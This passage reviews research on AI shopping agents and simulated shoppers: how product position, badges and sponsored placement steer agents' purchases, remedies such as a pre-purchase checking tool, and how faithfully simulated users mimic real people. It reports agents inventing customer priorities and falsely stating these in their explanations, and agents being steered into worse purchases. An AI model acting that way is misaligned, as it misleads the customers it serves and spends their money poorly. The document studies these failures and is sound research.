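In the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues asked for a good product for "a typical person" with no particular requirements. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each product a score, adding or subtracting points for each feature:

> chance of buying a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all eight products

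For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and being in the second column adds another 0.557. Since e^(1.781) is about 5.9, a product in that position is about 5.9 times as likely to sell as an identical one in the bottom right corner, where the position adds nothing. The same calculation for eight identical products gives these chances:

| | Top row, 1st | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Bottom right |
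|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 12% |

An agent that ignored position would have a 12.5% chance of buying each product. All three models favoured the top row, but not the same position within it. These preferences can also change with an update. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

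Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also persisted when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so page layout can't be the only cause.

Small changes in wording can affect sales. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of about 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by almost 24 points.

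### Badges and their price

The same statistical model can express the effect of a badge in money. It asks how much the shop could raise the price of a product with the badge before the agent became no more likely to buy it than before:

> highest price with the badge ÷ original price = e^(effect of the badge ÷ sensitivity to price)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to the score, and its price sensitivity is 1.623, so the badge offsets a price 1.92 times as high. A shop could add the badge to a $60 bag and raise the price to about $115 without making Claude less likely to buy it. The equivalent price increase was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The customer in this experiment had no budget, so the result doesn't show that a badge could lead an agent to exceed an $80 limit. The agents handled simple budgets well, so a badge probably wouldn't have made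 them overspend on a page like this one.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* also measures cues in money, because percentages can't distinguish between very strong cues. If two badges each lead an agent to buy the product nearly 100% of the time, they look equally powerful. Raising the product's price until the agent is indifferent can show that one badge is worth $5 and the other $50.

A "Sponsored" tag had the opposite effect from an endorsement, reducing a product's chance of selling from 10% to about 8% or 9% when its position stayed the same. But shops usually sell the tag together with a better position, which had a much larger effect in ACES.

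### CAVEAT: one right answer and two versions of the store

When several products are acceptable, a test like ACES can show that the store influenced the choice but not that the customer was worse off for it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving every request exactly one best product. Each request combines hard requirements with comparative preferences, such as the cheapest or lightest option. The best product meets every requirement and beats all other eligible products on every preference.

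The catalogue also contains near misses. Suppose the customer asks for the cheapest bag under $80 that holds a 16-inch laptop:

| Bag | Price | Holds a 16-inch laptop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | Yes | The best product |
| B | $75 | Yes | Meets both requirements but isn't the cheapest |
| C | $50 | No | Cheaper than A but breaks a dealbreaker |
| D | $95 | Yes | Over budget |

An agent that only looks for the lowest price will buy C, and one that stops at the first acceptable bag may buy B. Because one product is best on every preference, the researchers don't have to decide how much a customer would pay for a lighter bag.

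Each task runs in two versions of the store. The neutral version doesn't favour any products, while the steering version promotes some, for example by putting bag B in a sponsored slot at the top of the results. The request, the products and the final prices are identical in both, and the agent can find every relevant fact before buying. If it buys bag A in the neutral store and bag B in the steering store, the presentation caused the mistake, unless the difference is due to chance variation between runs.

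The benchmark has nine simulated marketplaces, including general shopping, groceries and short-term lodging. Its 52 main tasks have about 70 products each. Li and colleagues chose the promoted products at random but always excluded the best one, so the store's interests conflict with the customer's in every task. Real shops sometimes promote the product that suits the customer best, so the benchmark is a stress test, and its results don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops.

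### From 79% to 17%

Across five models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral store and 17.3% in the steering store. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning effort set to low, resisted the steering best, but its rate still fell from 91% to 54%. Across all five models, agents bought a promoted product in 63% of runs in the steering store, but bought the same products in only 1.3% of runs when the store didn't promote them.

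The researchers also scored how well each purchase served the customer's preferences. A product that breaks a hard requirement scores 0, and the best product scores 1. Bag A is $20 under the $80 limit, while bag B is $5 under, a quarter as much. Squaring that quarter gives B a score of about 0.06.

| Model | Average score, neutral store | Average score, steering store | Bought a promoted product, steering store |
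|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.93 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Grok 4.3, low effort | 0.91 | 0.15 | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 0.63 | 0.11 | 53% |

Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the neutral store but much worse in the steering store, so an agent that is good at finding the right product can still be steered. The averages don't show how many agents violated a dealbreaker, because a bag that costs too much scores 0 and a usable bag like B scores only slightly more.

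In a harder set of tasks, each catalogue has 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, now with high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs in the neutral store and in none of 50 runs in the steering store. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met all the requirements but wasn't the best. Decision alignment would be 100% for these purchases if the agent were a CustomerSim shopper and those first-page products were its recommendations, even though the customer had asked for the best product.

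CAVEAT can't show whether steering would lead an agent to buy something when it should buy nothing, because every request has a solution and leaving without a purchase always counts as a failure.

### Where the product appears matters more than its badges

Li and colleagues also turned on each steering method separately in the general store, using GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort. Each row covers 60 runs:

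| Steering method | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored products at the top | 63% |
| Ranking that favours certain products | 75% |
| Part of the price shown only on the product page | 83% |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 90% |
| Discount labels and reference prices | 93% |
| Extra steps for some choices | 95% |
| Trust badges and prominent reviews | 97% |
| Low-stock and popularity messages | 98% |
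| All eight together | 52% |

Li and colleagues conclude that every method reduces good purchases, but low-stock messages account for only one wrong purchase in 60, which could easily be chance. The evidence is much stronger for the steering methods in the top three rows.

The damage from sponsored placement in CAVEAT is compatible with the finding in ACES that agents avoided products with a "Sponsored" tag. ACES held position fixed when it measured the tag's effect, whereas CAVEAT also moved the sponsored product to the top. A product can gain far more from that position than it loses from the tag.

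Badges had small effects in CAVEAT but large ones in ABxLab and ACES, most likely because the customer's request determined which product was best in CAVEAT. In ABxLab's strictest test, two products had the same price and rating and the customer had no preferences, so the agent had almost nothing but a label to choose by. However, GPT-5.6 Sol is also a much newer model. Running it in ABxLab would show how much of the difference comes from the instructions and how much from the model.

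### Three ways the request gets lost

Li and colleagues read 200 runs to see how agents went wrong, then designed experiments to test what they had noticed. The most important problem was that agents stopped searching too soon. In one experiment, they moved a product that wasn't the best from its normal place to a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The new position therefore made agents more likely to buy the product once they had opened its page, as well as more likely to open it.

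The second problem is that the order of the customer's words affected what the agent bought. The researchers asked for a product with two qualities, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first quality mentioned in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed. In its explanations, the agent claimed that the customer had given priority to that quality.

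Li and colleagues call this "objective drift". The agent was wrong to invent a priority, but none of the products it had looked at was best on both criteria, so it needed some way to choose. Its earlier mistake was to stop searching after at most three pages, when a later page had a product that was best on both.

Agents also settled on a product before checking an important fact. In one test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the customer needed appeared only on the product page. GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it was this one. All the information was accurate and available, but the agent had compared the wrong prices.

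### Vague instructions and costly details

Tool-Lab, a test by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, makes such missing facts easy to trace. The agent has to request each piece of information about a product separately, so the log shows which facts the agent had when it chose. If one bag of coffee costs $9 for 12 ounces and another costs $20 for 32 ounces, the second costs less per ounce (about 63 cents, compared with 75). An agent that never requests the weights can't calculate this.

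The researchers tested eight models with either a vague goal or a specific instruction to find the lowest price per unit of weight. Looking up a detail was either free or carried a simulated cost of $10. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports how often the agents chose the coffee with the lowest unit price:

| | Free details | $10 per detail |
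|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |

The wording of the goal made a difference of only 5 points when details were free, compared with 54 when they were costly. Agents with a vague goal often skipped the weight and the cents. This could be partly because Tool-Lab oddly split dollars and cents into separate fields, but agents still sometimes left out the weight in a follow-up test with the whole price in one field.

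The 29% doesn't necessarily mean the agents shopped badly. If looking up the weight really cost the customer $10, paying that to save a few dollars on coffee would make no sense. An agent with a vague goal could reasonably skip the lookup, while one told to find the lowest unit price had a reason to pay. The result is more worrying if agents also skip information to avoid a slow page or an extra click, which would barely affect the customer. A researcher could test this by replacing the $10 charge with a short delay.

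### More thinking and a check before buying

Raising a model's reasoning effort can reduce the effects of steering. In CAVEAT's general store, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 52% of runs with low effort and 90% with high effort. GPT-5.5 rose from 12% to 50% with medium effort but did not improve further with high effort. Older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, never bought the best product in the steering version of this store.

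*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern over 7,000 sessions with five models. Position influenced the final choice mainly when reasoning effort was low. The agents also searched more widely than human shoppers and depended less on a listing's rank when deciding what to inspect. This is encouraging, but it isn't enough when the best product is hidden among 2,112. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 50 of those runs even with high effort.

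Li and colleagues therefore built a two-part remedy. Before browsing, the agent writes down the customer's requirements and preferences, including only the priorities the customer stated. Before buying, it can call a tool that checks whether it has searched enough and whether any unknown fact could change the decision. For comparison, they gave another group of agents the same advice as a written prompt, without the record or the tool.

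| | Usual setup | Written advice | Record and checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, general store | 12% | 30% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products | 0% | 13% | 80% |

The written advice made agents work almost as long as the full remedy did, so extra effort alone can't explain the difference. On the large catalogues, the tool alone reached 67% and the record alone 7%. This fits the earlier finding that agents failed there because they stopped searching. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so the gap between the tool alone and the full remedy is two purchases.

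The remedy is especially suited to CAVEAT because every request in the benchmark has a best product, so it is always worth looking further. The full remedy took 2.6 times as long as the usual setup. A customer buying a laptop would probably accept the wait, but one buying toothpaste might prefer the first acceptable tube. The agent can't tell how thorough a search the customer wants unless the instructions specify it.

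Smaller models also need to be able to use the tools. Qwen3.5-27B never bought the best product with the usual setup and bought it in only 4% of runs with the remedy. Li and colleagues then trained it on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol and on corrections to its own mistakes with laptops. When shopping for other types of product, the trained model bought the best one in 11 of 48 runs (23%).

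## OPeRA and other studies of real shoppers: is a consistent agent a realistic one?

A delegate that ignores its user's dealbreaker has made a mistake. The same choice is less clearly a mistake for a simulated shopper, because real customers sometimes break their own rules.

Suppose 100 people each say they will pay at most $80 for a bag. A salesperson offers them only bag D, which costs $95, and 20 of them buy it anyway. A delegate shopping for any of these people should refuse bag D, or at least ask before spending the extra $15. A simulated shopper that always refuses also follows its persona perfectly, but it predicts no sales when 20 people bought the bag.

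### Two standards for a simulated shopper

CustomerSim holds a simulated shopper to the same standard as a delegate. The main argument for this is that developers can interpret a purchase only if they know what the shopper should have done. If the shopper sometimes breaks its budget at random, they can't tell whether the sales agent talked it into the purchase. A strict standard also catches purchases that look human but result from a model's error. A model that no longer applies the $80 limit buys bag D, as would a person who loves it, but the model might also buy a bag for $300.

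The alternative goal is a simulated shopper that breaks its dealbreakers about as often as real customers do, and in similar circumstances. A company forecasting sales needs a figure close to 20, and one testing whether its sales agent pressures people needs simulated shoppers that can give in to pressure. Shoppers that never give in will make every sales agent look harmless.

The two standards need different scores. Researchers can use an answer key for the strict standard, with 100% as the best possible result, but for the realistic one they have to compare the simulated shopper with people. Simulated shoppers that copied all 100 customers exactly would get only 80% from CustomerSim's formula, because 20 of them would buy a bag outside the acceptable set.

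A persona can partly reconcile the two by stating how flexible the customer is, as Barbara's did in the Orange study. But whoever writes the persona has to know how flexible real customers are.

### When people buy what they called unacceptable

Consumer researchers Green, Krieger and Bansal warned in 1988 that stated dealbreakers are unreliable, because survey respondents choose options with features they had earlier called unacceptable.

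There are at least two possible reasons. The customer may have called a strong preference a dealbreaker, in which case buying the product is no mistake. Or the dealbreaker may have been real, and the customer overlooked it or gave in, and will regret the purchase. Asking customers a week later whether they would buy the same product again would help distinguish the two cases.

This is less of a problem for CustomerSim's answer key than for anyone using its simulated shoppers to predict what real customers will do. Crystal, the 82-year-old who wants jeans for under $50, exists only as a written description, so her limit is whatever the description says. How flexible real customers are probably also depends on the dealbreaker. Many people would stretch a $50 budget by a few dollars, but few people with a nut allergy would try a product containing nuts.

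### OPeRA: what shoppers did and why

To compare models with real shoppers, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OPeRA*, recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers and had them keep a browser extension installed for four weeks. The extension recorded their clicks, searches and scrolling, along with the pages they saw, and at random moments asked them to explain what they had just done. Participants' answers to questions about their background, personality and shopping habits became their personas. The full dataset covers 692 shopping sessions by 51 people, with 604 explanations.

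Wang and colleagues then gave four models a shopper's history up to some point in a session and asked for the next action. A prediction counted only if it matched exactly, down to the button or the search text:

| Model | Correct next action, with persona | Correct next action, without persona | Exits predicted correctly, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 22.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 1 |
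| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |

The personas didn't improve these predictions. They didn't clearly make them worse either, since GPT-4.1's scores with and without personas differ by only five of the 902 actions tested. Personas did slightly help most of the models with the easier task of predicting what kind of button the shopper would click.

The last column is more relevant to dealbreakers. Shoppers left without buying 40 times in the test, and Claude and Llama never predicted an exit. GPT-4.1 predicted 29 exits, but 24 came when the shopper did something else. Wang and colleagues suspect that models are too focused on completing a purchase.

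OPeRA can't show how often people break their dealbreakers, because its survey covered general habits, such as how much people care about brands, rather than the requirements for a particular purchase. The extension also didn't record the checkout page, so a "purchase" in the data means someone clicked a button such as "buy now". A follow-up study could ask shoppers at the start of each session what would rule a product out, then check what they ordered. Giving a model the same list would show whether it breaks dealbreakers more or less often than the shoppers do.

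### 31,865 sessions and too many purchases

A companion study, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had no personas but used much more data. Its 31,865 Amazon sessions came from 3,526 people who had agreed to share their data. The researchers also asked models for the exact next action, and they graded predictions of how each session ended using an F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most of the real purchases and few that didn't happen.

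| Model | Correct next action | F1 score for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.69% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and reasons | 17.26% | 33.9% |

The reasons in the last row came from Claude, which wrote a plausible explanation for each recorded action. They added little to next-action accuracy but helped more with predicting the outcome. Fine-tuning as a whole raised Qwen's accuracy by 13 points. The 5.4-point improvement that Lu and colleagues highlight is the fine-tuned Qwen's lead over DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

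An accuracy of 17% is less bad than it sounds, because exact matching is a strict test. In one session, a shopper searched for "disney gift" and then "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search exactly, while Claude clicked on a gift card in the first set of results, which a different shopper might well have done. Nobody knows how well one person would predict another's next click, so there is no human score to compare with 17%. The models also read a simplified version of the page's code, while the shoppers could see the pictures.

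Only 4,432 sessions, or 14%, ended in a purchase. If the test sessions had the same mix, a program that predicted a purchase every time would have an F1 score of about 24%, higher than any prompted model's. Lu and colleagues found that prompted models bought far too often and carried on with sessions that people had abandoned. They suggest that benchmarks like WebShop encourage this by rewarding completed purchases.

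CustomerSim's shoppers were too ready to buy products that broke their dealbreakers, and real shoppers usually leave without buying anything. Rejecting more of those products would therefore make the simulated shoppers both more consistent and more realistic. But real shoppers also leave when a suitable product is available, perhaps to think about it or because they are interrupted. CustomerSim would count some of those exits as wrong rejections.

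How often real shoppers leave also varies between datasets. In OPeRA's filtered data, 39% of sessions ended in an exit, compared with 86% here. OPeRA recruited people who were planning to buy something and discarded sessions with fewer than five actions, both of which would favour purchases. A developer who wants a simulated shopper to leave as often as real customers do therefore needs data from customers in a similar situation.

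### Forty shoppers and their digital twins

A model that predicts one action at a time always sees what the person really did before, so it can't stray from the person's path. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead let models complete whole tasks on their own. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers then gave each person's persona to a model, which repeated the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

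The twins' decisions about whether to buy closely matched those of their humans, with an F1 score of 0.9. However, if about 82% of the human sessions ended in a purchase, a twin that always bought something would get the same score.

Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, which is one or two matches in 80 sessions. The twins started with fairly similar questions, but the conversations soon diverged. The low match rate is weak evidence that the twins chose badly, since Amazon may sell dozens of products that would suit the same person. A better test would be to show each participant their twin's choice and ask whether they would have accepted it. This would allow for a set of acceptable products, as CustomerSim does, instead of requiring one exact match.

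### PAARS: right on average, wrong about individuals

Some uses of simulated shoppers don't require each one to match a particular person. Mansour, Perelli and colleagues (2025), in *PAARS*, a study from Amazon, distinguish individual alignment from group alignment. Individual alignment compares each simulated shopper with its own human counterpart. Group alignment compares the overall pattern of choices, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

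> divergence = sum over all outcomes of (human share × log(human share ÷ simulated share))

A divergence of 0 means that the two groups made each choice equally often. Here is how four groups of simulated shoppers would score in the bag D example, where 20 of the 100 customers bought the bag despite their $80 limit:

| Simulated shoppers | CustomerSim score | Same decision as their own customer | Divergence |
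|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 leave | 100% | 80% | Infinite |
| The same 20 buy | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 buy, but not the same 20 | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 60 buy, including the same 20 | 40% | 60% | 0.33 |

The first group follows its instructions perfectly but has the worst possible divergence, because it assigns zero probability to something that 20 people did. The third group has the best possible divergence, even though 40 of its shoppers made the wrong decision for their customer. Group averages can hide the rules that individuals follow, as they may have in ABxLab's comparison with people.

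Mansour and colleagues argue that group alignment is enough for A/B tests, in which a shop compares two versions of a page. If simulated shoppers as a group prefer the same version as real ones, it doesn't matter which shoppers preferred which version. Lu and colleagues consider current models too inaccurate for A/B tests because small differences in how often shoppers take each action could reverse the result. This objection is also about group alignment. Both could be right if models can detect a large improvement to a page but not a small one.

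Unlike in OPeRA, personas clearly helped in PAARS. When models guessed what a customer had searched for before viewing a product, adding a persona raised the average similarity to the real search from 0.59 to 0.69. One likely reason is that a PAARS persona includes the customer's shopping history, and past purchases may reveal more about a customer's next search than answers to a personality test.

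### Hesitator: a shopper that can put off a decision

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, tried to build human hesitation into the simulated shopper itself. Their program, Hesitator, was published in May 2026 and makes each decision in three steps:

1. It removes products that break a hard constraint, such as the budget.
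2. It gives each remaining product a weighted score for the customer's preferences, and rejects them all if the best score is too low.
3. If a product passes, it calculates the chance that the customer buys now instead of putting off the decision.

The third step depends on how overwhelming the choice is. A model rates factors such as the number of products and how hard they are to compare. The persona adds the customer's time pressure and *preference uncertainty*, meaning how unsure they are about what they want. Li and colleagues combine these into a single number, *d*, using results from a published analysis of 99 experimental findings on choice overload. The chance of buying is then:

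> chance of buying = sin²(arcsin(√0.5) − *d* ÷ 2)

The chance is 50% when *d* is 0 and falls to 26% when *d* is 0.5. A customer who hesitates can continue the conversation and may still buy later.

Adding these steps to other simulators had a large effect. PersonaLens, for example, originally bought electronics in 60% of conversations when the choice was easy and 70% when it was overwhelming. With the new steps, it bought in 90% and 35%. But the formula is designed to make purchases fall when the choice is overwhelming, so this doesn't show that the size of the fall is realistic. The 50% starting point is also an assumption, which Li and colleagues chose as a neutral value. A shop could replace it with the share of its own customers who buy after finding something suitable.

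Hesitator makes wrong rejections more humanlike but doesn't model people who knowingly break a dealbreaker. Preference uncertainty affects whether the customer decides now, but it doesn't change how much weight they give each preference. Hesitator might still break dealbreakers by accident because, according to the paper's formal description, the first step runs only when the sales agent offers more than three products. With three or fewer, a bag that costs too much could still get the highest score because of its other features.

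### How a simulated user changes someone else's score

Errors by simulated shoppers also affect the scores of the agents tested with them. The best evidence comes from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which ran the customer service benchmark τ-bench and changed only the model playing the user. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company comparing two agents could easily mistake a 9-point difference caused by the simulated user for a better agent.

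They also had people from four countries play the user in 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants. This shouldn't be compared with the figures above, which cover all 115 retail tasks. For the 18 tasks, the researchers chose three at each of six levels of success with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. The difference of about 5 points hides much larger ones:

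| | Simulated user | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate tasks | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 tasks | 50% | 45.2% |

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the researchers selected them. They chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five attempts, but an agent that normally solves a task one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with one generic simulated user would miss.

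*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people and 31 simulated users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier than people did. These models volunteered more information and were less likely to show annoyance. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for people.

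Making a simulated user act more like a person is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on what they had learned about people and tested it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Similarly, the style prompt in CustomerSim made some shoppers sound more natural but make worse decisions.

### Repairing the instructions in τ-bench

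Some unrealistic behaviour comes from the instructions given to the simulated user, not from the model. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every τ-bench task and found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks gave the simulated user too little detail. For example, the instructions might tell the user to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two cards and the answer key accepts only one. The simulated user then has to guess, and the agent fails if the guess is wrong.

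Cuadron and colleagues clarified the instructions and corrected errors in the answer key. They then tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

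GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Because the repairs changed both the instructions and the answer key, the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a new version called τ³-bench in March 2026. Its description, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes based on this analysis, including clearer instructions, corrections to impossible constraints, and fallback instructions for users who can't have their first choice.

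The two studies with human participants used the original τ-bench, so some of the failures they recorded may be due to flaws in the benchmark. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures.

Leaving details out of a persona doesn't make a simulated shopper behave more like an undecided person. A real customer with two cards usually knows which one they want to use, or doesn't mind. If they don't mind, the instructions should say so and the answer key should accept both cards. If a shopper might pay $95 despite an $80 limit, the persona should say what would change their mind, so that a test can distinguish a customer who gives in from a model that has lost track of the budget.
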